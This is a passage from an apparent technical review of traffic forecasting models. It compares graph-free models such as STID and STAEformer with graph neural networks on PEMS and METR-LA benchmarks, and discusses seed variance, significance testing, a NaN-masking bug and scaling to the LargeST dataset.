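All sensors share the same layers, and the network distinguishes them only by the label E_i. On PEMS04, these labels account for 307 × 32 = 9,824 of the model's about 120,000 parameters. The forecast for one sensor uses no readings from the others, which influence it only through training, because the shared layers are trained on data from all of them.

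STID therefore uses almost the same information as HA+LR, namely the calendar and one sensor's readings from the last hour. On PEMS04, its MAE in BasicTS+ is 18.35, 8 percent below HA+LR's 20.03 and practically equal to D2STGNN's 18.32. On this dataset, a non-linear network can close nearly the whole gap between HA+LR and one of the best graph models without input from any other sensor.

### Similar pasts, different futures

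A label helps so much because the network can learn to treat sensors differently even when their recent readings match. Suppose that two sensors have both counted about 200 vehicles every five minutes for the past hour. One is near an office district where the evening rush is about to begin, and its count will rise to 300. The other will stay at 200. Without labels, a shared network that receives only the readings and the time must give both sensors the same forecast, and any forecast between 200 and 300 has an average error of 50 vehicles.

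Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ST-Norm*, called this problem spatial indistinguishability. Shao and colleagues later measured it with two ratios. For every time t and every pair of sensors i and j, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two past windows, A^P, and of the two future windows, A^F. A pair counts as indistinguishable if its pasts are similar (above 0.9) but its futures are not (below 0.5):

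$$r_1=\frac{\#\{A^P_{t,i,j}>0.9 \text{ and } A^F_{t,i,j}<0.5\}}{T\,N^2}$$

$$r_2=\frac{\#\{A^P_{t,i,j}>0.9 \text{ and } A^F_{t,i,j}<0.5\}}{\#\{A^P_{t,i,j}>0.9\}}$$

The symbol # means the number of cases, T is the number of time steps and N is the number of sensors. If 400 of 1,000 pairs have similar pasts and 20 of those 400 have different futures, r₁ is 2 percent and r₂ is 5 percent. The ratio r₁ measures how common the problem is overall, and r₂ measures how often a similar past is misleading.

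Both ratios were much higher for METR-LA, PEMS-BAY, PEMS04 and PEMS08 than for data on electricity use, exchange rates and weather. But the measure is crude. Cosine similarity ignores the level of a series, so steady speeds of 60 and 30 count as identical. On raw readings, it would also treat some detector failures as different futures. If two sensors both record 60 but one fails after ten minutes and records zeros for the rest of the hour, the similarity of their futures is only 0.41.

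A graph can also solve this problem, by mixing in readings from neighbouring sensors. If the roads around the office district are already filling up, those readings make the two sensors' inputs different. A label can only describe what is always true of a sensor, such as a location near offices or on a ramp, so the model needs readings from other sensors to account for a lorry blocking the road two miles away today.

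Shao and colleagues removed the labels from STID and the links from AGCRN to see how much each route contributes. Without labels, STID's MAE rose from 3.12 to 3.58 on METR-LA and from 1.56 to 1.80 on PEMS-BAY, about 15 percent each. Without links, AGCRN's MAE rose from 3.16 to 3.36 and from 1.60 to 1.70, about 6 percent each. AGCRN could still tell the sensors apart because it also has a recurrent network adapted to each one. The 6 percent is therefore closer to a measure of how much other sensors' readings alone help, at least for this model. On exchange rates and electricity transformer readings, where indistinguishable pairs are rare, removing either component improved the forecasts.

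The original STID paper reports a similar ablation on PEMS04. Removing any of the three labels made the forecasts less accurate, and removing the sensor label reduced accuracy the most.

Labels also improve graph models. *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2023) reports that they help DCRNN a lot, because it treats all sensors alike, and help less in models that already have sensor-specific parts. In most settings, a recurrent network with labels but no graph was more accurate than graph models without labels. Some of the gain that papers attribute to a better graph may therefore come from the sensor embeddings used to build it.

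### What the other models use instead of a graph

The four models remove different things, so their results answer different questions.

| Model | Year | Replacement for the graph layers | Other sensors' readings used in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Norm | 2021 | two kinds of normalisation | average and spread over the whole network |
| STID | 2022 | sensor labels | none |
| SimST | 2023 | neighbours' readings as plain inputs, and sensor labels | nearby sensors |
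| STAEformer | 2023 | labels for each sensor and time step, and attention | all sensors |

ST-Norm adds two normalised copies of the data to each layer of a network with sliding time filters, much like those in Graph WaveNet. Temporal normalisation compares each value with the same sensor's recent average, and spatial normalisation compares it with the average of all N sensors at that moment:

$$\tilde z_{i,t} = \gamma\,\frac{z_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t+\epsilon}+\beta$$

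where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation across sensors, γ and β are trainable and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving γ and β aside, a speed of 40 becomes −1 when the network averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but 0 when the whole network has slowed to 40. The network can then distinguish a local jam from a general slowdown. Deng and colleagues argue that a learned graph does much the same by comparing each sensor with suitable others, but has to search all pairs of sensors to find them.

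In ST-Norm's ablation on Californian traffic data, the plain network had an MAE of 3.96. Adding Graph WaveNet's learned graph lowered it to 3.03, and adding the two normalisations instead lowered it to 2.83. Using both gave 2.77, only 2 percent lower than the normalisations without the graph. Temporal normalisation alone, which uses no other sensor's readings, gave 2.90. In BasicTS+, however, ST-Norm has a higher error than Graph WaveNet on five of the six datasets.

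SimST gives each sensor the past readings of its neighbours as additional inputs. On the speed data, each sensor has nine input series: its own readings, those of the three closest neighbours in each direction, and the average of all direct neighbours in each direction. On the flow data, where the road map has few links, Liu and colleagues used only the sensor's own series and the two averages. An ordinary time-series network processes these inputs. Just before the forecast, SimST combines the result with a sensor label of 20 numbers that has passed through a small network.

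Removing the label clearly made SimST less accurate on both PEMS04 and METR-LA. Removing the neighbours' readings made little difference on PEMS04, where a sensor has 1.1 neighbours on average, but a larger one on METR-LA, where the average is 7.3.

SimST's accuracy also depends on how Liu and colleagues trained it. A graph model usually trains on the whole network at once, so all sensors' readings from the same hour are in the same batch. SimST handles each sensor separately, so a batch can mix windows from different sensors and times. When Liu and colleagues removed this mixing, SimST became less accurate than Graph WaveNet and STG-NCDE, and they call the training strategy indispensable. The comparison with graph models is therefore partly a comparison of training methods, although being able to train this way is a benefit of removing the graph layers.

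*STAEformer* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the most extensive use of labels. It gives every sensor a separate list of 80 trainable numbers for each of the twelve input steps, or 294,720 numbers on PEMS04. Standard attention layers then process the data across time steps and then across sensors. The model has no road map, but one could fairly say it uses a graph with all possible links, because each sensor's forecast can draw on data from every other sensor, with weights that change with the traffic.

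| Version of STAEformer | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 18.22 | 19.14 | 13.46 |
| without labels for sensor and time step | 21.63 | 22.37 | 15.00 |
| without time of day and day of week | 18.92 | 20.21 | 15.00 |
| without attention across time | 18.50 | 19.87 | 13.83 |
| without any attention | 25.17 | 27.71 | 19.96 |

Removing the labels raises the error by 11 to 19 percent. The ablation doesn't include a version that lacks only the attention across sensors, which would be the most useful one for judging the graph. Removing all attention raises the error on PEMS04 from 18.50 to 25.17, but it leaves little except the labels and a linear output layer. Most of that increase probably comes from losing the non-linear layers rather than the attention across sensors, since STID reaches 18.35 in BasicTS+ with no exchange between sensors.

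### Accuracy on the six datasets

BasicTS+ includes STID and ST-Norm, so they can be compared with graph models under one protocol. The table shows MAEs averaged over twelve steps. A minus sign means STID has the lower error.

| Dataset | ST-Norm | STID | Graph WaveNet | D2STGNN | STID against Graph WaveNet | STID against D2STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.03 | 2.88 | +3.0% | +8.3% |
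| PEMS-BAY | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.52 | −1.9% | +2.6% |
| PEMS03 | 15.32 | 15.33 | 14.59 | 14.63 | +5.1% | +4.8% |
| PEMS04 | 19.21 | 18.35 | 18.80 | 18.32 | −2.4% | +0.2% |
| PEMS07 | 20.59 | 19.61 | 20.44 | 19.49 | −4.1% | +0.6% |
| PEMS08 | 15.39 | 14.21 | 14.67 | 14.10 | −3.1% | +0.8% |

STID beats Graph WaveNet on four traffic datasets and loses on two, METR-LA and PEMS03. The original STID paper tested the first four but not the other two, so its near-perfect record against graph models depended partly on which datasets it covered.

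The day of the week may explain much of STID's lead over Graph WaveNet. Martin and colleagues list learned labels for it in STID and D2STGNN but not in Graph WaveNet. When Liu and colleagues added the day of the week to the recurrent version of SimST, its error fell by 2.6 percent on PEMS04, 3.6 percent on PEMS07 and 1.9 percent on PEMS08. These reductions are about as large as STID's leads. D2STGNN is a closer match for STID because it also has these labels, and it is less than 1 percent more accurate than STID on these three datasets.

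SimST's own results look similar. Without the day of the week as an input, the recurrent version has an MAE of 19.19 on PEMS04 and 3.16 on METR-LA, compared with 19.33 and 3.06 for Graph WaveNet. Liu and colleagues used official scores for the baselines where these existed and otherwise ran the models with recommended settings. On PEMS04, Graph WaveNet's MAE of 18.80 in BasicTS+ would put it slightly ahead of SimST there too, though the protocols differ.

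STAEformer has a lower MAE than STID on PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08, at 18.22, 19.14 and 13.46. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that it does better than the baselines on most measures on all six datasets, but on PEMS03 six of the eleven baselines have a lower MAE. Graph WaveNet has the lowest, at 14.59, compared with 15.35 for STAEformer.

### Training and running costs

The simpler models are often presented as a way to save computing time, and for STID the saving is large. These are the times, in seconds, in BasicTS+ for one pass through the training data.

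| Model | PEMS04 (307 sensors) | PEMS07 (883 sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| STID | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| ST-Norm | 16.9 | 73.5 |
| Graph WaveNet | 16.9 | 94.5 |
| DCRNN | 57.7 | 324.8 |
| D2STGNN | 124.8 | 748.5 |

STID takes a fifth of Graph WaveNet's time per pass on PEMS04 and a seventh on PEMS07. Total training time also depends on the number of passes, which these figures don't include. In theory, ST-Norm's computing time grows in proportion to the number of sensors and a learned graph's grows with the square of that number, but ST-Norm and the learned graph take the same time on PEMS04.

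SimST forecasts faster than Graph WaveNet but does not train faster. The version with sliding time filters forecasts 3.3 to 5.7 times as many samples per second as Graph WaveNet. The recurrent version takes 24 seconds per training pass on PEMS04, compared with 19 for Graph WaveNet, because it trains in small batches. For a network of a few hundred sensors, both SimST and Graph WaveNet are fast enough to forecast every five minutes.

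### The case for keeping the graph

Defenders of graph models point out that a queue grows backwards along the road and affects the next sensor after a delay. *Eliminating Propagation Delay* (2026) proposes a model that shifts sensors' readings in time to account for these delays. Replacing the time-shifted links between sensors with simultaneous ones made its forecasts worse on PEMS04 and PEMS07. This is evidence for one kind of graph over another, but the result doesn't show that a graph is better than a label, because every version in the ablation still exchanges information between sensors.

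STID's results at different horizons fit the physical argument better. In the original paper, STID ties with Graph WaveNet at 15 minutes on PEMS-BAY and has a 3 percent lower error at 60 minutes. On PEMS04 its lead grows from 2.7 to 4.6 percent. Like HA+LR, STID does relatively worse at short horizons, where neighbours' readings should help most. Its day-of-week input could produce the same pattern, since calendar information matters more at longer horizons.

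METR-LA provides the best evidence for using road graphs. All five BasicTS+ models that use the road map, including STGCN and DCRNN from 2018, are more accurate there than STID and ST-Norm. Liu and colleagues also concede that SimST falls slightly short on METR-LA, where sensors have many neighbours. The flow datasets may be an unfair test of road graphs, because their maps have about one link per sensor and so contain little information. But sparse maps can't fully explain the results, because STID also beats Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, which has as many links per sensor as METR-LA.

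Even METR-LA does not show that a model needs the road map itself. STAEformer uses no map, yet its 60-minute error of 3.34 is lower than that of its best graph baseline. *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that Graph WaveNet performed about as well with only its learned graph as with only the road graph. The choice of links still matters. In *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026), guiding the model with random links sometimes gave worse forecasts than attention with no imposed structure. Accuracy on METR-LA seems to depend on access to the right sensors' readings, whether a map, a learned graph or attention provides it.

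A more practical objection is that labels exist only for sensors in the training data. If a road authority installs a new detector, STID has no label for it and needs further training. A model that applies the same rule to every sensor and its neighbours can, in principle, include the new detector as soon as someone adds it to the map. *Unveiling the Inflexibility of Adaptive Embedding in Traffic Forecasting* (2024) makes this argument and adds that trained labels can overfit. On some datasets, the models it tested did worse with trained labels than without them.

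This objection also applies to many graph models. Graph WaveNet and AGCRN build their graphs from trained embeddings of each sensor, so they can't place a new sensor in the learned graph. DCRNN can handle a new sensor because it relies only on the road map, but it is among the less accurate models on the flow data. The features that improved benchmark accuracy therefore made both kinds of model harder to transfer.

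### Progress without a graph

STID came out of traffic forecasting research, so its success is progress for the field, though some readers take it as proof that there has been none. On PEMS04 its error is 6.7 percent below DCRNN's 19.66, almost the same improvement as D2STGNN's 6.8 percent, and a training pass takes a sixteenth of DCRNN's time. The rerun scores reflect a real gain on this dataset since 2018, but achieving it doesn't require a graph.

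Results on METR-LA support the opposite conclusion about the graph. STID's error there is 3.12, worse than DCRNN's 3.03 from four years earlier. D2STGNN's error is 2.88. The models that improved on DCRNN on this dataset all let sensors exchange information.

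## Repeated runs and the size of chance differences

Many of the gaps between rerun models are very small. In BasicTS+, D2STGNN's error on PEMS04 is 0.03 vehicles lower than STID's, and Shao and colleagues give only one score per model and dataset. Retraining a model with only the random seed changed would probably shift its error by more than 0.03 vehicles. Researchers have to train each model several times to tell a better design from a lucky run.

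### What a seed changes

A program generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. In a neural network, these random numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the training batches and other random steps, according to *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic conflicts at junctions. Runs with different seeds end with different weights and slightly different errors. With the same seed, hardware and software, the result can be identical. In *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026), Ghaffari, Pirttikangas and Gilman repeated a finished run and got the same losses to four decimal places.

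Papers that repeat their runs usually report the mean error Ē and the standard deviation s. For n runs with errors E₁ to Eₙ,

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(E_k-\bar E)^2}$$

The standard deviation, s, describes how far a single run typically lies from the mean. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller, at s/√n for n runs. With three runs, s is only a rough estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a measured s of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from 0.06 to 0.69.

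The spread also reflects only the steps that the researchers randomised again for each run. Ghaffari and colleagues' comparison includes GC-MoE, a model that combines three trained forecasters using a small network that sets the weight of each. They retrained only the small network for each seed, and GC-MoE's standard deviation was at most 0.01 on every dataset. Retraining the three forecasters as well would probably have produced a wider spread.

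*Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2023) gives an idea of how much results usually vary between seeds. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of its model's MAE ranged from 0.6 percent of the mean on PEMS04 (19.55 ± 0.12) to 2.3 percent on METR-LA (3.44 ± 0.08). If two models vary equally, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.9 to 3.3 percent here. For comparison, individual papers typically claim gains of 2 to 4 percent.

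### Eight baselines and three seeds

In October 2026, Ghaffari and colleagues published a comparison of their new model, SAGT, with eight baselines on six datasets. SAGT is a transformer that replaces attention between all pairs of sensors with a learned operation that needs less computation. All models used the same data pipeline and error calculation, and each score is the mean of three runs with different seeds. The table shows MAEs averaged over twelve steps, with standard deviations, for the five Californian datasets.

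| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN (2018) | 3.13 ± 0.00 | 1.69 ± 0.01 | 20.36 ± 0.13 | 23.54 ± 0.59 | 16.66 ± 0.07 |
| DCRNN (2018) | 3.59 ± 0.39 | 2.03 ± 0.10 | 20.71 ± 0.09 | 30.43 ± 1.35 | 15.64 ± 0.06 |
| AGCRN (2020) | 3.19 ± 0.01 | 1.62 ± 0.01 | 19.40 ± 0.05 | 20.66 ± 0.04 | 15.86 ± 0.11 |
| StemGNN (2020) | 3.71 ± 0.28 | 1.92 ± 0.06 | 22.96 ± 0.51 | 33.47 ± 7.32 | 17.53 ± 0.55 |
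| MegaCRN (2023) | 4.19 ± 0.24 | 1.68 ± 0.03 | 19.91 ± 1.15 | 28.00 ± 4.05 | 15.42 ± 0.30 |
| PDFormer (2023) | 3.09 ± 0.04 | 1.58 ± 0.01 | 18.23 ± 0.06 | 22.96 ± 0.68 | 15.27 ± 0.82 |
| STAEformer (2023) | 2.99 ± 0.05 | 1.57 ± 0.02 | 19.13 ± 0.16 | 20.47 ± 0.09 | 14.79 ± 0.11 |
| TESTAM (2024) | 2.99 ± 0.05 | 1.53 ± 0.01 | 18.73 ± 0.03 | 20.05 ± 0.14 | 14.64 ± 0.15 |
| SAGT (2026) | 3.12 ± 0.01 | 1.63 ± 0.03 | 18.89 ± 0.13 | 20.57 ± 0.05 | 14.39 ± 0.11 |

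On METR-LA, STAEformer and TESTAM both have an error of 2.99, only 4.5 percent below STGCN's 3.13. SAGT is eight years newer than STGCN but has almost the same error. On PEMS04 and PEMS08, the best model's error is 10 to 14 percent below STGCN's.

Most of the standard deviations are below 0.2, but some models are unstable. MegaCRN's error on PEMS07 is 28.00 ± 4.05, and StemGNN's is 33.47 ± 7.32 because two of its three runs got stuck early and stopped. A single published score for such a model could be several points from its average. This would matter less to a road authority, which could train the model several times and keep the run with the lowest validation error.

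### Testing a difference

SAGT has the lowest error on PEMS08, with 14.39 against TESTAM's 14.64. Welch's t-test, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists among the basic tools for such comparisons, divides the difference between two means by its uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{\bar E_1-\bar E_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}=\frac{14.64-14.39}{\sqrt{0.15^2/3+0.11^2/3}}=\frac{0.25}{0.107}\approx 2.3$$

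The threshold for t depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how precisely the runs estimate the spread. Here there are about four, so t would have to exceed roughly 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in about one comparison in eleven. The 95 percent confidence interval for SAGT's advantage runs from −0.06 to 0.56 vehicles. SAGT may well be better than TESTAM on PEMS08, but the results from three seeds are not enough to establish that.

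SAGT and STGCN differ by 2.27 vehicles on the same data, with an uncertainty of 0.075. This gives a t of about 30, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. SAGT's lead over STAEformer is smaller, at 0.40 vehicles, but its t of 4.5 still passes the threshold.

Ghaffari and colleagues suggest treating differences smaller than the standard deviations as ties. That rule is lenient for three seeds. If two models have the same standard deviation s, their means must differ by about 2.3s to pass the t-test with three seeds each, 1.5s with five and 0.9s with ten.

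*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated grid world, gives a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a true difference δ four times out of five:

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}\right\rceil$$

V is the variance of the difference between one run of each model. For SAGT and TESTAM it is 0.11² + 0.15² = 0.035, if their runs vary independently. Detecting a gap of 0.25 vehicles would take five seeds per model, and detecting a gap of 1 percent would take 14. With so few runs, the formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed.

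Failing the test doesn't show that two models are equally good. On PEMS07, MegaCRN's error is 7.4 vehicles higher than SAGT's, but its runs vary so much that t is only 3.2, below the threshold of 4.3 for two degrees of freedom. A difference that passes the test may also be too small to be useful. Manibardo and colleagues say, for example, that traffic managers can ignore an error of one car when 300 pass in an interval. On PEMS08, where about 230 vehicles pass a sensor in five minutes, SAGT's lead over TESTAM is a quarter of a vehicle.

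### The disagreement over DCRNN

In this rerun, DCRNN's error on METR-LA averages 3.59 ± 0.39 over three runs, compared with 3.03 in BasicTS+. One unlucky run can't explain the gap, even with so wide a spread. No value in a set of three can lie more than 1.155 standard deviations from their mean, so even the best run had an error of at least 3.13. DCRNN shows the same problem on the other datasets, while AGCRN's scores in the two studies almost match.

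| Dataset | DCRNN, BasicTS+ | DCRNN, Ghaffari and colleagues | Difference | AGCRN, BasicTS+ | AGCRN, Ghaffari and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.03 | 3.59 | +18% | 3.16 | 3.19 | +1% |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.59 | 2.03 | +28% | 1.60 | 1.62 | +1% |
| PEMS04 | 19.66 | 20.71 | +5% | 19.28 | 19.40 | +1% |
| PEMS07 | 21.16 | 30.43 | +44% | 20.68 | 20.66 | 0% |
| PEMS08 | 15.23 | 15.64 | +3% | 15.78 | 15.86 | +1% |

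AGCRN's results match closely, so differences in data handling or error calculation are an unlikely explanation. The cause is more likely to be how each study trained DCRNN. Ghaffari and colleagues kept each baseline's published learning rate and, where memory allowed, its batch size, to avoid favouring their own model. But they used one schedule for all models, which divided the learning rate by ten after 25, 45 and 65 passes through the data. DCRNN's published learning rate should have suited the two speed datasets, but the shared schedule or another shared setting, such as the weight penalty, may not have suited them.

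The choice of DCRNN score changes the apparent progress more than the choice of seed does. STAEformer's score of 2.99 on METR-LA is 17 percent below a DCRNN score of 3.59 but only 1 percent below one of 3.03. A shared pipeline therefore doesn't guarantee a well-trained baseline, and repeated runs may not reveal the problem. On PEMS08, for example, DCRNN's standard deviation across runs is 0.06, but its score is 0.41 higher than in BasicTS+.

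Some newer models also do worse than expected. MegaCRN's average error on METR-LA is 4.19, no better than the weekly historical average. It is also well above the 3.38 in MegaCRN's paper for 60 minutes, the hardest horizon. On PEMS08, STAEformer has an error of 14.79, compared with 13.46 in its paper. SAGT's 14.39 is the lowest error for a single model in this comparison, but STID (14.21) and D2STGNN (14.10), which are not among the eight baselines, have lower errors in BasicTS+.

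### Undefined values counted as zero error

While reproducing TESTAM, Ghaffari and colleagues found a fault in its released code that can produce NaN ("not a number") in two formulas. The model contains three sub-networks, called experts, and a gate trained to weight each one. To create training labels for the gate, the code sets the worst expert's loss to zero and divides all the losses by their sum. If the other losses are also zero, this divides zero by zero, which gives NaN. The second formula multiplies zero by the logarithm of a gate weight. If that weight is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the product is also NaN.

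Any sum or product that includes a NaN (an undefined value) is itself NaN, so one NaN in the training loss can turn all the model's weights and forecasts into NaN. The masked error function then replaces NaN with zero, which hides the failure. The model appears to make no errors, and the program can save it as the best version so far.

If a program counted undefined forecasts as perfect, an error of exactly zero would look suspicious, but a partial failure could go unnoticed. With 4 percent of a model's forecasts undefined, a true MAE of 3.00 would appear as 2.88, a difference as large as many published gains.

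Ghaffari and colleagues added checks that prevent the undefined values without changing the method. With this repair, TESTAM was the strongest baseline overall, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the fault. The researchers report no scores from the unrepaired code, so it is unclear whether the fault affected any published result.

### Five seeds against one published score

*ST-GFM*, from November 2026, reports results from five seeds on METR-LA and three on PEMS-BAY, but its main tables compare them with single scores from other papers. At 60 minutes on METR-LA, its error is 3.098 ± 0.017. TITAN's published error is 3.08, which is 0.018 lower, but a single score can't show whether TITAN would keep that lead in another run. *ST-GFM* therefore does not claim statistical significance for these comparisons. Its results on PEMS04 and PEMS08 come from single runs.

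*ST-GFM* uses ± for a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, while Ghaffari and colleagues use it for the standard deviation. Written as a 95 percent confidence interval, SAGT's 14.39 ± 0.11 would be 14.39 ± 0.27.

*ST-GFM* retrained STAEformer, which allows a fairer comparison, but the result comes from a single run. The retrained STAEformer's error at 60 minutes on METR-LA was 3.21, 0.11 above the new model's. In the three-seed rerun, STAEformer's standard deviation across seeds at that horizon was 0.06, so the gap is less than two standard deviations, and an unlucky seed could account for much of it. On PEMS-BAY, the gap is 0.23 and STAEformer's standard deviation was 0.02. Seed variation can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although poor training settings still could.

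There seems to be no published count of how many traffic forecasting papers report repeated runs. The closest substitute is a remark in *ST-GFM* that the papers its baselines come from report single numbers. On the speed data, those baselines are twelve models published between 2018 and 2025.

### One short test period

All the seeds in a study share one test period, so a small standard deviation across seeds does not show how the models would compare in other weeks. Manibardo and colleagues criticised papers that train on one month of traffic and test on one week, and recommended using at least a full year of data. Test periods in the standard datasets are also short, at 12 to 36 days. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) used a year of data from 498 detectors on English trunk roads and tested its model on the last 73 days.

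Even the number of weekend days in the test period affects the reported error. On METR-LA, the 60-minute error of ST-GFM is 2.58 on weekends and 3.11 over the whole test period, about a quarter of which falls on weekends. This implies a weekday error of about 3.29. A period of 24 days can contain six, seven or eight weekend days. With eight instead of six, the overall error would be about 3.05, or 2 percent lower, without any change to the model. Models tested on the same days share this advantage, but it can skew comparisons between papers that use different splits.

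PEMS04 has about 3,400 test windows, but they come from only 12 days, and a long jam affects many windows at once. One remedy is to treat each day as a single observation. Suppose one model's error is 0.25 vehicles lower on average, and this daily advantage has a standard deviation of 0.6. Over 12 days, the standard error of the average is 0.6/√12 = 0.17, and the t-statistic is about 1.4. Over 48 days, it would be about 2.9. More seeds would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of days.

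*Lift Out, Kick In* (2026) averages each model's errors over the random seeds and then tests whether the difference between two models holds across forecast start times, allowing for the overlap between windows. On TaxiBJ, a dataset of taxi traffic in Beijing, its new model had a 5.3 percent lower error than the best baseline and beat it with four of five seeds, but with only 20 start times the p-value was 0.20. On ride-hailing data, a smaller gain of 3.0 percent had a p-value of 0.01 because there were 178 start times.

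Errors at different sensors are not independent either. *Probabilistic Traffic Forecasting with Dynamic Regression* (2023) found that Graph WaveNet's errors on PEMS08 were correlated between sensors and between forecast steps. *Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting* (2022) found that the errors of STGCN and DCRNN on METR-LA persisted from one time step to the next, including between neighbouring sensors. If the errors of N sensors have an average correlation of r, the sensors carry only as much information as

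$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With r = 0.1, the 170 sensors of PEMS08 count as about nine or ten. A significance test that treats every forecast as a separate piece of evidence will therefore find almost any difference significant. *ST-GFM* reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for a difference between weekday and weekend traffic, but calls it nominal because the windows overlap.

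The choice of sensors adds variation when a model has to forecast for roads it wasn't trained on. *Traffic Forecasting on New Roads Using Spatial Contrastive Pre-Training (SCPT)* (2023) trained a model on METR-LA 36 times, combining six seeds for the initial weights with six random sets of held-out sensors. Changing the held-out sensors affected the error at least as much as changing the initial weights.

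### Choosing the best of many variants

Researchers usually try many versions of a model before they publish one. Suppose ten versions are equally accurate, each is run once, and the error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16 vehicles, as STAEformer's does on PEMS04. The lowest of the ten errors will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.25 vehicles, below the true mean, so selection alone produces an apparent gain of 1.3 percent. Averaging three seeds for each version would reduce this gain to 0.14 vehicles. Choosing the version on validation data instead of test data also reduces it, but may not remove it, because a lucky run can have a lower error on both datasets.

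The development of SAGT shows how hard it is to judge small design changes. On PEMS04, the largest improvement came from replacing an older time-series component with a transformer, which lowered the error from 25.05 to 19.14. The components that Ghaffari and colleagues present as new then lowered it to 18.89, but this drop of 0.25 gives a t of about 1.9, below the threshold. On PEMS08, adding one of those components, an attention mechanism for the frequencies in each sensor's readings, raised the error of an earlier version from 14.65 to 15.00. Removing it from the final model left the mean error unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.29.

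That change in spread is a reason for caution about ablation studies that run each variant only once. *ST-GFM* assumes that its variants have the same standard deviation as the full model. Most of its ablation effects are large enough to be distinguishable from chance even if this assumption is somewhat wrong, but the smallest, an increase of 0.03 on PEMS-BAY, might not be.

A large results table creates a similar problem, because some differences will look significant by chance. *ProcessLight* (2026), a paper on traffic signal control, made 90 comparisons with five seeds each. Even with no real differences, four or five of the 90 would be expected to pass a 5 percent test. The paper therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/90, the next below 0.05/89, and so on. The new method had the better mean in 88 comparisons, and 81 of those differences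 remained significant. The SAGT paper compares its model with eight baselines on six datasets and three error measures, for a total of 144 comparisons.

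## Whether the gains carry over to larger networks, later years and practical use

The six standard datasets each cover between 170 and 883 sensors on Californian highways for two to six months. Researchers have developed models on them for years, so the models' rankings may partly reflect these particular roads and periods. Larger and newer datasets can be used to test whether the rankings hold elsewhere.

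### LargeST: up to 8,600 sensors

*LargeST* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) released traffic flows from 8,600 Californian sensors for 2017 to 2021. Three subsets cover San Diego (716 sensors), the Bay Area (2,352) and greater Los Angeles (3,834). The researchers also reran ten neural models, using only 2019 data in 15-minute steps to make this feasible for the slower ones. With 15-minute steps, the twelve forecast steps reach three hours ahead instead of one. The table shows average MAEs for eight of the models.

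| Model | San Diego | Bay Area | Los Angeles | All of California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (no graph) | 26.73 | 27.88 | 28.12 | 26.95 |
| DCRNN (2018) | 20.86 | 22.35 | 22.73 | 21.81 |
| STGCN (2018) | 20.35 | 23.03 | 22.48 | 21.48 |
| Graph WaveNet (2019) | 18.12 | 20.78 | 21.23 | 21.08 |
| AGCRN (2020) | 18.43 | 20.55 | 20.61 | out of memory |
| STGODE (2021) | 19.52 | 21.86 | 22.02 | 20.72 |
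| DGCRN (2021) | 17.65 | 21.10 | 21.02 | out of memory |
| D2STGNN (2022) | 17.38 | 20.71 | 22.35 | out of memory |

In San Diego, D2STGNN's error is 17 percent below DCRNN's, a much larger gap than in the BasicTS+ rerun of the standard datasets. Graph WaveNet, a 2019 model, achieves most of that reduction, and D2STGNN improves on it by only 4 percent. That lead doesn't carry over to the larger networks, where D2STGNN is 0.3 percent better than Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area and 5 percent worse in Los Angeles. AGCRN has the lowest error in both regions, although it was less accurate than Graph WaveNet on all six standard datasets.

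The ranking also depends on the error measure and the forecast horizon. On all of California, STGODE has the lowest MAE, but its RMSE is 10 percent higher than Graph WaveNet's. Graph WaveNet's MAE is 12 percent lower than STGCN's for forecasts 45 minutes ahead, but 10 percent higher for forecasts three hours ahead.

The 73-day test period is longer than those of the standard datasets, but it covers only one season, from late October to the end of December. Liu and colleagues report one score per model, and their only simple baseline uses the latest reading as the forecast for the next three hours. A weekly average or HA+LR would have been a much harder test, since calendar methods do relatively well at long horizons.

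### How memory limits affect the ranking

Liu and colleagues trained each model on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, starting with a batch size of 64 and reducing it if the model didn't fit. On the data for all of California, Graph WaveNet ran with a batch size of 32, DCRNN with 16 and STGODE with 12. Five models, including D2STGNN, didn't fit even with a batch size of 4.

The limits therefore affected the newer models most. In Los Angeles, D2STGNN ran with a batch size of 4 and fewer layers, so its poor score there is weak evidence about the full design. But a road authority with similar hardware would face the same limits. In the Bay Area, D2STGNN took 145 hours to train and Graph WaveNet took 11, and their errors were almost the same.

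Halving the batch size is a mild handicap for Graph WaveNet. Its learned graph may be a bigger problem on large networks, because SoftMax divides a total weight of one among all the sensors. Suppose one useful neighbour has a score of 5 and all other sensors have a score of zero. The neighbour's weight is then

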